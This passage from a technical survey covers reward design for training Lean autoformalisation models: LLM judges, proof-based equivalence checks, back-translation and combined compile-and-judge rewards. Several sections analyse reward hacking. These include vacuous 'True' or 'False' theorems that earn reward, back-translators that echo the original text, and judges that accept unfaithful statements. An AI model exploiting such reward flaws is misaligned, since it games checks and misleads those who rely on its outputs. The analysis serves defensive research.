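A model trained for the task can replace a general one. CriticLean-14B, a judge with 14 billion parameters, was trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is easier to set up for a judge than for a translator, because a judge's answer is one of two words. Once experts have labelled a pair of statements, a program can compare the verdict with the label without a second judge. However, this reward would check only the verdict, so a judge could earn it by rejecting an unfaithful statement for the wrong reason.

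On the developers' own benchmark, judges trained this way beat strong general models, both open and proprietary. In an outside test by Chen and colleagues, however, CriticLean-14B came fourth of seven judges in accuracy on expert-labelled statements, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GPT-5.

For efficiency, Chen and colleagues nevertheless used CriticLean-14B to score the final statements when they trained ReForm, and kept the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B for evaluation. The training set had 2,048 problems and the policy made 16 attempts at each, so one pass through the data produced up to 32,768 statements to judge. CriticLean-14B had a precision of 80.7% in their test, so about one in five of its approvals was wrong.

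### Rating each condition separately

A language model that gives a single verdict on a whole statement can miss a small mismatch in one hypothesis. LeanScorer, the evaluation method of Yu and colleagues, first has a language model list the conditions and conclusions of the original problem as formulas, without solving it. A second call then compares each item with the Lean code and rates it as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. This call also checks for missing or implicit conditions.

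A missing condition or a real mathematical difference is a major inconsistency. Minor inconsistencies include equivalent statements in a different form and details such as an omitted function domain. Yu and colleagues also meant the minor category to allow for some of the language model's own mistakes.

To combine the ratings, they use a Sugeno integral, a method that scores sets of items and can therefore penalise combinations of faults. Let *f* be 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 for a minor inconsistency and 0 for a major one. Order the *n* items from the lowest rating to the highest, and let $M_i$ be the set of the first *i* items. The score is

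$$S = \max_i \min\big(f_i,\ \mu(M_i)\big),$$

where μ depends on the number of perfect matches *a* and minor inconsistencies *b* in the set:

$$\mu(M) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M \text{ has a major inconsistency} \\ 1 & \text{if } M \text{ is the full set and every item matches perfectly} \\ 0.9\,a/n & \text{if } b = 1 \\ \max\big((1-0.2b)\,a/n,\ 0\big) & \text{if } b \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

Because the items are ordered from worst to best, any major inconsistency appears in every set, so a single one reduces the score to 0, as Yu and colleagues intended. With no major inconsistency and at least one perfect match, *S* equals μ for the full set. A translation with three perfect matches and one minor inconsistency scores 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675, while one with two perfect matches and two minor inconsistencies scores 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.3.

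Yu and colleagues set the passing threshold at 0.6. A formal statement with two minor inconsistencies always fails, because its score is 0.6 multiplied by a fraction below 1. For a problem with four or more items, a statement therefore passes exactly when it has no major inconsistency and at most one minor one.

The example in LeanScorer's prompt shows how strict this is. The problem is to prove that *s* < *t*, where *s* and *t* are numbers written with *n* digits in base *q* and the leading digit of *s* is smaller than that of *t*. The sample answer rates seven items. It marks the Lean version's slightly different digit numbering as correct, but rates two definitions as minor inconsistencies because they are not literal translations. The Lean conclusion is *s* ≤ *t*, which is weaker than the original, so it is a major inconsistency and the score is 0. If the conclusion had been right, five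 perfect matches and two minor inconsistencies would have given 0.6 × 5/7, or about 0.43, and the translation would still have failed. Cases like this may explain some of the faithful statements that LeanScorer rejects.

Yu and colleagues compared LeanScorer with the plain prompt, using DeepSeek-V3 for both, on a part of Gaokao-Formal to which they had added some incorrect translations. The plain judge had a precision of 73% and a recall of 100%, while LeanScorer had a precision of 94% and a recall of 89%. For every 100 faithful statements in the test, the plain judge also approved about 37 unfaithful ones, while LeanScorer approved about 6 and rejected 11 of the faithful ones. The plain judge's result is weaker than it looks, because a judge that accepted everything would also have a recall of 100%, and its precision would equal the share of faithful statements in the test.

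Mathesis seems to have been trained with the plain judge. The semantic reward in its GRPO stage depended on the verdict "Appropriate", which comes from the plain prompt, not from LeanScorer's ratings.

Checking items one by one can miss errors in how a theorem's parts fit together, which also affects its meaning. LeanScorer passed some statements whose conclusion was `True`. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the code containing all the conditions and the intended conclusion, even though that conclusion was among the hypotheses.

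### Requiring two judges to agree

In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined two judges, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, and accepted a statement only if both approved it. Each judge also writes a short explanation, and when they disagree, the system returns the explanation from the judge that rejected the statement. The formaliser, ATF-32B, calls the judges as a tool while writing and revises its statement in response. The researchers used the judges' verdicts as feedback and to select training examples, not as a reward in GRPO, but the verdicts could serve as one.

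They built a demanding test for the judges from 800 problems with correct formal statements, spread over eight areas of mathematics. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter each statement in several ways and kept the altered versions that still compiled and matched the original in more than 95% of their characters. People confirmed that the meaning had changed.

QwQ-32B alone approved 8.3% of the altered statements and Qwen3-32B alone approved 9.5%. Requiring both to approve lowered this to 5.8%, but it also lowered recall from 67.6% for QwQ-32B and 73.7% for Qwen3-32B to 59.7%, so the pair rejected about four in ten correct statements.

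If the two judges' errors were independent, both would have approved only about 0.8% of the altered statements. In fact, Qwen3-32B also approved 70% of those that QwQ-32B wrongly approved. Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen team, and similar training may have given them similar weaknesses. Judges from different developers might share fewer errors, but this experiment did not include such a pair.

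### Tests on expert-labelled statements

ConsistencyCheck, Chen and colleagues' test of judges, uses errors that people made. It contains 859 human-written formal statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. Two experts compared each statement with the original problem, and a more senior third expert settled disagreements. In one unfaithful statement, a polynomial's constant term √11 became 11, and a degree of "at most 80" became "less than 80".

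| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 84.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| CriticLean-14B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 84.7% | 79.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.9% | 75.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93.3% |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the experts' labels. Most of the 859 statements are faithful, so a judge that approved everything would be right more than half the time. Accuracy also treats approving an unfaithful statement and rejecting a faithful one as equal errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first because it rejected very few faithful statements, but GPT-5's approvals were more often correct.

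Some of the disagreement comes from conventions. Several miniF2F problems ask for a value, and the formal version states the answer. The experts labelled these statements unfaithful if the original text did not contain the answer. A judge that accepts such statements loses accuracy here, although it might be usable in training when the prompt supplies the answer.

QwQ-32B accepted 95.4% of the faithful statements in ConsistencyCheck but only 67.6% of those in the test by Guo and colleagues. The two teams used different problems and gave the model different instructions. Recall and precision can therefore change substantially with the model, the prompt or the set of statements.

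### Planted errors and real ones

The errors a policy makes during training can differ from those used to test the judge. Huang and colleagues measured specificity on planted errors. When a language model plants an error by adding, dropping or changing a condition in a correct statement, a side-by-side comparison can usually find the difference. Some real errors can't be found this way. In the earlier example about sets of matrices, the Lean version looked like a word-for-word translation and was false only because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A judge can catch this error only by taking that definition into account, and a model told to plant an error is unlikely to produce one like it.

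The ProofNet results allow a rough check of the judge's false-acceptance rate. Chen and colleagues' experts found errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written statements, which Huang and colleagues had used as correct examples when they measured recall. A perfect judge would have accepted only 61.5% of them. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.82%, so at least 15% of the statements were both faulty and approved, or about 40% of the faulty ones. Its false-acceptance rate on planted errors was only 6.5%. The comparison assumes that both teams used the same versions of the statements and that the experts' labels are right, but some mismatch would not close a gap this large.

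Guo and colleagues compared the two-judge tool with human experts on statements that formalisers wrote. Three experts reviewed each of 100 outputs per benchmark from four systems and decided by majority. The table shows the share of outputs that the tool and the experts each accepted. CombiBench consists of combinatorics problems, and the other two benchmarks cover a wider range.

| Formaliser | FormalMath-Lite: tool / experts | ProverBench: tool / experts | CombiBench: tool / experts |
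|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 64.8% / 70% | 46.0% / 59% | 14.0% / 7% |
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B | 73.1% / 75% | 49.7% / 57% | 25.5% / 18% |
| Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B | 85.4% / 92% | 79.7% / 81% | 36.3% / 22% |
| ATF-32B | 94.5% / 95% | 89.8% / 85% | 65.4% / 49% |

On the first two benchmarks, the tool was usually stricter than the experts, which is consistent with its low recall. On CombiBench it was more lenient than the experts with every system. Of ATF-32B's 100 CombiBench outputs in the review, 90 compiled and 49 were faithful, so 41 compiled but had the wrong meaning. To accept 65% overall, the tool must have approved at least 16 of these 41, or about 40%, compared with 5.8% of planted errors. This is a rough estimate because the tool's figures average 16 attempts per problem, while the experts saw only one.

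ATF-32B revises its statements until the tool accepts them or it runs out of attempts, so the errors left in its outputs tend to be ones the tool misses. But the Goedel formaliser had no access to the tool, and the same calculation gives a similar result for it, with at least 14 approvals among 38 statements that compiled but were unfaithful. Much of the problem therefore exists even without optimisation against these judges. Combinatorics problems are hard to translate, and their translations also seem hard to judge.

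LeanScorer's precision also fell on new material, from 94% in its own test to 70% when experts later reviewed translations of Gaokao-Formal problems that Mathesis produced before its DPO training.

Comparing judges on the same outputs reveals some errors even without expert labels. Huang and colleagues had three models judge the same textbook translations by one of their trained formalisers. On uproof, 14.4% of the formaliser's attempts compiled. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.6% of all attempts, GPT-4o 5.8% and DeepSeek-V3 5.4%. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 must therefore have disagreed on at least a fifth of the compiling statements, and one of them was wrong each time.

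A false-acceptance rate measured on a fixed test at the start of training may not hold later, because the policy learns to write more of the statements the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

The judges in these tests are models from 2024 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues used newer ones in 2026, but they mainly reviewed rejections. Most rejections of the GPT-5.2 agent's translations were justified, but few rejections of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were. As translations improve, fewer of them deserve rejection, so mistaken rejections can make up a larger share of all rejections even if the judging is no worse. The false-acceptance rate on the two stronger models' translations remains unknown.

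## Comparing the output with a reference or with the original text

A semantic judge gives a verdict without a proof that a program could check. Such a proof may be possible if the problem has a reference statement, which is a Lean version that people have written or checked. The model's output is also in Lean, so it may be possible to prove that each statement implies the other. For problems without a reference, some researchers reward similarity in meaning, for instance between the original text and a translation of the Lean statement back into prose.

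### Proving two statements equivalent

Two faithful translations of one sentence can differ in variable names, the order of hypotheses and the choice of Mathlib definitions, so requiring an exact match with the reference is too strict. Lean's definitional equality ignores variable names and unfolds definitions, but it is also strict. For a natural number *n*, *n* + 0 is definitionally equal to *n*, but 0 + *n* is not.

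Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) loosened this notion into BEq, or bidirectional extended definitional equivalence, in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*. A program compares statements P and Q as follows.

1. It gives Lean statement Q with `sorry` as its proof, so that Q is available as if it were a proved theorem.
2. It tries to prove P with `exact?`, a command that searches Mathlib and the available hypotheses for a result that finishes the proof.
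3. If `exact?` fails, a language model with 20 billion parameters writes several short proofs, using only eleven permitted commands.
4. A proof counts only if it uses Q.
5. The program then assumes P and tries to prove Q in the same way. The statements are equivalent under BEq if both directions succeed.

In one pair that passes, both statements say that a finite group *G* of even order has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. They differ only in the hypothesis that the order is even, which is `Fintype.card G % 2 = 0` in P and `Even (Fintype.card G)` in Q. The proof of P from Q uses `exact?` to convert P's hypothesis into Q's, then applies Q. The reverse direction works the same way.

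A second pair is just as faithful but fails. The problem is to show that a real function *f* is constant if |*f*(*t*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ |*t* − *x*|² for all *t* and *x*. One version concludes that there is a number *c* such that *f* is the function with constant value *c*. The other concludes that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) for any *x* and *y*. Deriving the first from the second takes three lines after the opening:

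```lean
  use f 0
  ext x
  exact Q f hf x 0
```

The first line supplies *f*(0) as the constant, the second reduces the claim to showing *f*(*x*) = *f*(0), and the third proves this equality from Q. All three commands are on the permitted list, but the language model did not find the proof, so BEq treats the two statements as different.

Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 compiled statements from two models, each paired with its ProofNet reference. Four experts judged 70 of the pairs equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of these and none of the other 130, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 73%. Checking only for definitional equality identified 8 of the 70. A language-model judge, DeepSeek-V2.5 with 16 votes per pair, accepted 60 of the 70 but also 25 pairs that the experts had rejected.

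BEq missed 19 equivalent pairs, 10 of them because its search was too weak, as with the constant function. In the other 9, the two statements differed in ways that are minor in prose but substantial in Lean. For example, in a pair about infinitely many primes, one statement used a type whose members are primes and the other used a set of natural numbers.

The check needs to prove implication in both directions, because a theorem with an extra hypothesis follows from the faithful version and can pass a one-way test. When Liu and colleagues required only one direction, using `exact?` alone, 16 non-equivalent pairs passed.

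BEq also catches errors that a reader could easily miss. In one pair, both statements seem to say that sin(π/12) is an algebraic number, but one uses `pi` instead of Mathlib's constant `Real.pi`. Lean treated `pi` as a real variable, so that statement claims that sin(x/12) is algebraic for every real number x. This can't be derived from the reference, so BEq rejected the pair.

### Widening the search

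BEq+, a variant from Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, replaces the language model with a fixed series of strategies, so it needs no graphics processor. In each direction it tries three approaches in order:

- It runs `exact?`, restricted so that the assumed statement is the only theorem it can use.
- It matches the conclusion of the assumed statement to the goal, then tries to prove each hypothesis that the assumed statement requires. For the groups of even order, this leaves only the task of showing that the order is even.
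- It derives the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact, then tries to get from there to the goal.

The second and third approaches finish with automated commands for logic, arithmetic and algebra. To test the method, Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 model-written statements with references and human labels. The restricted `exact?` search alone recognised 30.9% of the faithful statements, and the full series recognised 48.3%. This recall is not directly comparable with BEq's 73% because the statements differ and the labels record whether each statement matches the original text, not the reference.

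### BEq as a training reward

*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses BEq as the reward in GRPO. A candidate earns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. A separate compile reward is unnecessary because a statement that doesn't compile already earns 0.

The researchers chose the strictest version, which uses `exact?` and no language model, after comparing it on 320 model outputs with a version that added a 20-billion-parameter prover. Adding the prover found only 3 more matches, took 12 minutes instead of 3, and required eight graphics processors. The extra time and hardware matter because each training step sampled 32 candidates for each of 32 problems, or 1,024 statements to check.

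The training set had about 5,800 problems with references, most of them from the FormalMATH collection and the rest from sets such as PutnamBench, miniF2F and ProofNet. Over 450 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347. Its average BEq@1, the share of test problems on which a single attempt is equivalent to the reference, rose from 0.258 to 0.303. The smaller gain on the test problems suggests that some of what the model learned applied only to the training problems. The test gain is still better evidence of improvement than a rising reward alone, because the researchers had removed overlaps between the training and test sets.

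However, BEq@1 applies the same test as the reward, so it misses the same errors. Guo and colleagues' expert review, described in the previous section, covered the 32-billion-parameter version of StepFun-Formalizer and the older Kimina-Autoformalizer on the same three benchmarks. The table compares the experts' acceptance rates with the BEq@1 scores that Wu and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B: BEq@1 / experts | StepFun-Formalizer-32B: BEq@1 / experts |
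|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH-Lite | 35.1% / 70% | 40.5% / 75% |
| ProverBench | 13.3% / 59% | 26.7% / 57% |
| CombiBench | 2.6% / 7% | 6.9% / 18% |

Only about half of StepFun-Formalizer's faithful outputs on the first two benchmarks passed BEq, even if every output that passed was faithful. On ProverBench, StepFun-Formalizer's BEq score was twice Kimina-Autoformalizer's, yet the experts accepted about the same share of each model's outputs. Training on references may have led StepFun-Formalizer to use the forms that reference writers prefer, which raises the BEq score without making more statements faithful. The comparison is rough because the experts saw only 100 outputs per benchmark and the two teams may have prompted the models differently.

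### What the reference costs

When BEq fails to match a faithful candidate to the reference, GRPO trains the policy to avoid that candidate's style. Suppose that in a group of 32 candidates, 8 pass BEq, 8 are faithful but written in a form that `exact?` cannot connect to the reference, and 16 are unfaithful. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passing candidates get an advantage of 1.73 and all the others get −0.58. The update therefore discourages the 8 faithful candidates that failed BEq as strongly as the 16 unfaithful ones. If all 32 candidates are faithful but fail BEq, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

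A full reward from comparison with a reference is far more trustworthy than one from a language model if the reference is right, but references are often wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean 4 references (31.8%) and published a corrected version. When the reference is wrong, a faithful translation normally earns 0 and a candidate with the same mistake earns 1. ProofNet's mistakes probably did limited damage to StepFun-Formalizer, because only 357 of its training problems came from it.

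References are also scarce. Wu and colleagues had about 256,000 suitable problems in ordinary language but references for only 5,800. They had already used those 5,800 for supervised fine-tuning, and they used them again for reinforcement learning. If the model had memorised the references, every candidate in a group would pass and there would be nothing left to learn. That had not happened here, since the average reward at the start was only 0.232. The gain on the test problems shows that reused data can still help, but there was no run on fresh problems to show how much larger the gain would have been without reuse. Su and colleagues' *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap* treats the amount of reuse as a setting to choose, like the learning rate.

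BEq is also of some use for problems without references, because it can compare a model's attempts with each other. Wu and colleagues had Kimina-Autoformalizer translate each problem 16 times, grouped the equivalent statements, and picked one from the largest group. This raised its score on FormalMATH-Lite from 35.1% to 45.9%, but on CombiBench only from 2.6% to 3.0%. They used the method to select data for supervised fine-tuning. Used as a reward, it would reinforce the translation the model already produces most often, even if that translation is wrong.

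### When unrelated theorems count as equivalent

A stronger proof search would recover some of the faithful variants that BEq misses, but it would also accept more wrong statements. Any two provable statements imply each other, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational".

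Logical equivalence to a reference has a serious problem as a reward, since most references are true theorems. A prover strong enough to prove the reference can also prove it equivalent to a vacuous statement whose conclusion is `True`. False references cause a similar problem, because a false statement implies everything, so any two false statements are equivalent. BEq's rule that a proof must use the assumed statement offers some protection, but Li and colleagues point out that a proof can name a statement without needing it. In StepFun-Formalizer's reward, the weakness of `exact?` was a safeguard, because the tactic can prove a reference from scratch only if Mathlib already contains something very close to it.

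Two papers from October 2026 measured how often proof-based checks can accept statements that are not equivalent. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that the two statements in each of 104 non-equivalent pairs implied each other. When the prompt asked only for proofs that compile, the model succeeded in both directions for 43 to 45 of the pairs, depending on the wording. Yu, Wu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Mathesis, built 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements for *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of these pairs as equivalent.

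Such pairs are rare among ordinary model outputs. Of 2,236 non-equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif, BEq+ accepted 2 in its default form and 16 when GPT-5.6 Luna helped with the search. These rates may rise once a policy trains on the reward, as may a judge's false-acceptance rate.

### Restricting what counts as a proof

SemantEq separates finding a proof from deciding whether it shows that two statements say the same thing. Li and colleagues allow only four kinds of step:

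- **Logical rearrangement**, such as changing the order of hypotheses.
- **Rewriting with a Mathlib equation or "if and only if" theorem**, such as replacing "*n* is even" with "*n* has remainder 0 on division by 2".
- **Change of variables**, such as substituting a particular value for a variable.
- **Structural weakening**, such as dropping one part of a conclusion or supplying an example to show that something exists.

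Two statements are equivalent if one chain of these steps leads from the first to the second and another leads back. Both chains are necessary because weakening a statement loses information. The rules allow the step needed for the constant-function pair, which uses *f*(0) as the constant, but they do not allow a proof to derive its conclusion from Mathlib alone.

A program checks the proof term, the complete proof that Lean builds from the written commands, to see how the proof uses the assumed statement. The version with an automatic search also tries to finish the proof without that statement and rejects the pair if it succeeds. Another check rejects proofs that derive their conclusion from contradictory hypotheses.

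On 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, this version had a precision of 100% and a recall of 65.6%, compared with 95.8% and 61.8% for BEq+. The recall figures depend on relabelling by Li and colleagues themselves, who reviewed the pairs labelled equivalent in the benchmark and changed 102 to non-equivalent, 88 of them after SemantEq had failed to accept the pair. The relabelling raised measured recall from 51.4% to 65.6% for SemantEq and from 48.8% to 61.8% for BEq+. With the original labels, SemantEq also made no false acceptances, while BEq+ made 8.

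SemantEq's rules do not depend on the prover, so a stronger prover can raise recall without loosening them. SemantEq's own search recognised 65.4% of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 81.1% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs and SemantEq checked them. The checker accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, including those for which the model had written proofs that compiled in both directions.

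Speed could limit its use in training. The search took a median of 2 seconds per pair on a laptop, but a mean of 30.5 seconds because some pairs took much longer. At that mean, checking the 1,024 candidates in one StepFun-Formalizer step would take almost 9 hours on one such laptop. A trainer could spread the work over many processors and set a time limit, though the limit would make the search miss some matches.

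Yu, Wu and colleagues instead compare the statements part by part. Their structure-aware equivalence first pairs up the variables of the two statements, then requires their hypotheses to be equivalent and, separately, their conclusions. A candidate whose conclusion is `True` therefore fails against an ordinary theorem with hypotheses, unless the theorem's conclusion holds without them. For statements without hypotheses, such as equations, the quantities on each side must also match, which separates 1 + 1 = 2 from other true equations.

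The rule excludes some legitimate rewording. It treats "if P then Q" and "if not Q then not P" as different, although mathematicians use them interchangeably. The constant-function pair also fails the rule, because *x* and *y* in one version have no counterparts in the other.

ACE, the program that applies the rule, certifies that the statements are equivalent, certifies that they are not, or reports that the search was inconclusive. On 787 pairs that both the original annotators and a new review considered equivalent, it accepted 57% to 59%, depending on the prover, and rejected about 32%. BEq+ accepted 61% in its default form. ACE accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs, and none of another 50 in which the researchers had made small changes to the meaning. LeanScorer, the judge that rates conditions separately, accepted 42% of these altered pairs.

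If a checker can also answer "inconclusive", a trainer could leave those candidates out of the group instead of scoring them 0. But most of ACE's missed matches are firm rejections, not inconclusive results, so the policy would still learn to avoid many faithful forms. Both SemantEq and ACE also need a correct reference, and as Li and colleagues note, a candidate that copies the reference's mistake still passes. Their developers tested them on fixed sets of pairs, so it is still unknown how a policy would adapt if either were used as a reward.

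### Rewarding similarity

Similarity scores give partial credit and need no proof search. The oldest ones count shared sequences of words or symbols. Liu and colleagues tested one of these, BLEU, on their 200 pairs. Even with the best threshold, it classified only 68.5% of the pairs correctly, barely better than the 65% a program would get by rejecting every pair.

Newer methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure for two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity,

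$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (2025) uses embedding similarity in its reward. ReLean, another system, draws on four learned signals. Several signals may catch different errors, but each is still a trained model's estimate, without a proof behind it.

A graded score helps with hard problems, where every candidate may fail BEq and get a reward of 0. Similarity scores still differ between those candidates, so the policy has something to learn from. However, the differences may have little to do with faithfulness. "The sum of two even integers is even" and "the sum of an even integer and any integer is even" share their topic and most of their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close, although the second statement is false. A faithful statement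 in unusual notation could score lower than either.

GRPO magnifies such small differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four candidates with similarity scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. If the differences of 0.01 come from wording, training pushes the policy strongly towards particular wording.

### Translating the Lean back into prose

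Cycle consistency avoids comparing prose with Lean directly. The reward takes three steps to compute:

1. The policy translates the original statement into Lean.
2. A language model, the back-translator, translates the Lean into prose.
3. An embedding model compares this prose with the original, and their similarity is the reward.

A condition lost when the problem is translated into Lean should also be missing when the Lean is translated back into prose. The method needs no reference, so it works for any problem. In an experiment from March 2026, a model trained with this reward reached a cycle-consistency score of 0.669, compared with 0.513 for supervised training. Training maximised the same kind of similarity that the score measures, so the gain shows that the policy learned to score better but is weaker evidence that the Lean became more faithful.

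The same study describes a way to exploit the reward, in which the back-translator echoes the original statement instead of translating the Lean code. The two texts then match perfectly, and the policy receives the full reward even if the Lean statement is unfaithful, for example if its conclusion is `True`.

A back-translator can echo the original text only if that text reaches it, most directly through its prompt. Leaving the original out of the prompt prevents this, but comments in the Lean code can also repeat the text, so they should be removed too, as Huang and colleagues did for their judge. The theorem's name can still give information away. If the policy drops the hypothesis that *b* is even but calls the theorem `sum_of_evens`, a back-translator may fill in the missing condition from the name. Replacing every name with a neutral one before back-translation would remove this clue.

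Even an honest back-translator can hide errors, because language models tend to write the familiar version of a theorem. If a formal statement omits one condition of a well-known result, the back-translation may restore it. Back-translation has already misled evaluators in this or a similar way. According to Li and colleagues, the study that questioned Herald's published accuracy found a large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review.

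## Combining the signals into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each candidate, so a trainer who uses both a compile check and a judge has to combine their results. Most designs either reward a candidate only if it passes both checks or add up the results, which gives partial credit to a candidate that passes only one.

### The conjunctive and additive forms

Let *C* be 1 if Lean accepts the candidate and 0 otherwise, and let *J* be 1 if the judge accepts it as faithful and 0 otherwise. The conjunctive reward is

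$$r_{\text{conj}} = C \times J,$$

which is 1 only if the candidate passes both checks. Huang and colleagues used this form in FormaRL. So did Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MathForm*, and Chen and colleagues apply it to the final statement in ReForm, alongside separate rewards for steps within an answer.

The additive reward is

$$r_{\text{add}} = C + J,$$

which can be 0, 1 or 2. Yu and colleagues used it in the first stage of Mathesis, before the stage that learns from a prover. They argue that the two checks capture independent requirements: a prover can't use a statement that fails to compile, and a statement with the wrong meaning is not the problem anyone wanted solved.

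Under the additive reward, code that doesn't compile can still earn a point. Huang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o translated the exercise about a complex function with constant real part, using names such as `is_open` and `differentiable_at` instead of Mathlib's current `IsOpen` and `DifferentiableAt`. They consider the translation's meaning correct, so a judge might well accept it, but it doesn't compile. The additive reward would then be 1 and the conjunctive reward 0.

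Suppose a group has four candidates, one for each combination of results. The conjunctive rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, and the additive rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Candidate | Conjunctive: reward / advantage | Additive: reward / advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both checks | 1 / 1.73 | 2 / 1.41 |
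| Only compiles | 0 / −0.58 | 1 / 0 |
| Only satisfies the judge | 0 / −0.58 | 1 / 0 |
| Passes neither | 0 / −0.58 | 0 / −1.41 |

Both rewards reinforce the candidate that passes both checks. The conjunctive reward discourages the other three equally, so it treats a good translation with one misspelt name the same as gibberish. The additive reward neither encourages nor discourages the two candidates that pass one check, and it discourages the one that fails both more strongly than the conjunctive reward does.

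### Groups without a full success

The difference is larger when no candidate passes both checks, because all the conjunctive rewards are then 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens often with a weak model. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed both checks on 4.04% of its attempts at ProofNet problems, and Huang and colleagues sampled four candidates per problem. If all the problems were equally hard, only 15% of the groups would contain both a success and a failure. The same calculation gives 64% for the easier miniF2F problems, where the model started at 22.54%. FormaRL trained on both sets together, so the miniF2F problems probably supplied most of the early signal.

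The additive reward still separates candidates in many of these groups. If one candidate compiles with the wrong meaning and the other three pass neither check, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The candidate that compiles gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a fully correct candidate gets under the conjunctive reward in the table. This can help a model that hasn't yet learned Lean's syntax and Mathlib's names, but a theorem that states only `False` also compiles and would get the same advantage.

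Whether a policy would drift towards such empty statements depends on how good its genuine attempts are. If a genuine attempt compiles with probability *p* and satisfies the judge with probability *q*, its average additive reward is *p* + *q*. `False` always compiles and a competent judge always rejects it, so it earns 1. Genuine attempts therefore do better on average only if *p* + *q* is greater than 1. When untrained Qwen2.5-Coder was tested on ProofNet, 6.73% of its attempts compiled, so the judge would have had to accept more than 93% of all its attempts for them to do better than `False`. Under the conjunctive reward, `False` earns nothing unless the judge mistakenly accepts it.

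Yu and colleagues initialised Mathesis from a much stronger model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, which was already trained to translate. In their tests, 83% of Kimina's statements for miniF2F compiled, and 61% both compiled and satisfied LeanScorer, so *p* + *q* is at least 1.44 and an empty statement would usually score below the group's average. On Gaokao-Formal, where the figures were 50% and 21%, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.71. The true sum may be higher, because the judge can also approve statements that fail to compile.

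### Weighted, stepped and graded rewards

An obvious adjustment is to give compiling a smaller weight than preserving the meaning. Yu and colleagues left this to future work, and they argue that GRPO's normalisation makes training insensitive to uniform rescaling and to simple weighting. This is true of rescaling but only partly true of weighting. If compiling is worth 0.2 and the judge's approval 0.8, the advantages in the table, from top to bottom, become 1.21, −0.73, 0.73 and −1.21. Training now discourages the candidate that only compiles. However, in a group where one candidate compiles and none satisfies the judge, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantage of the compiling candidate is again 1.73, so the smaller weight has no effect in groups where an empty statement is the best candidate.

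Weights have a more direct effect in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that does not compare answers to the same problem in this way. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Lean*, used it to train ReLean with four signals:

- the similarity between the original text and a translation of the Lean back into prose (weight 0.2)
- the overlap between the candidate's subexpressions and those of a reference statement (0.25)
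- the closeness of the whole candidate to the reference, measured by how many edits separate them (0.35)
- the compile check (0.2).

For each signal, a trained model predicted which of two candidates would score higher, and these predictions determined the policy's reward. This adds avoidable error to the compile signal, because Lean can check exactly whether a statement compiles. The model for that signal ranked only about 80% of pairs correctly.

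With all four signals, 26.6% of ReLean's statements for *Lean Workbook* problems compiled and passed an automatic check of meaning, up from 14.7% before reinforcement learning. With closeness to the reference as the only signal, 24.6% did. The other three signals together added only 2 percentage points on *Lean Workbook* and 1.7 on ProofNet.

A stepped reward gives credit for meaning only after a candidate compiles. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) uses one for repairing software, giving 0 if the code does not compile, 0.5 if it compiles but the judge rejects the repair, and 1 if it passes both checks. Text that fails to compile can no longer earn the judge's point. For the four candidates in the table, the rewards would be 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. A statement that only compiles is now reinforced, even though the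 group contains a fully correct one, because the two zeros pull the average below 0.5.

Su and colleagues keep the requirement that a statement compile but give no credit for compiling alone. A statement that fails to compile gets 0. One that compiles gets a score between 0 and 1 from Gemini Flash 3, which compares it with a reference statement. An empty statement should therefore score low, while a nearly correct one that compiles still provides a training signal.

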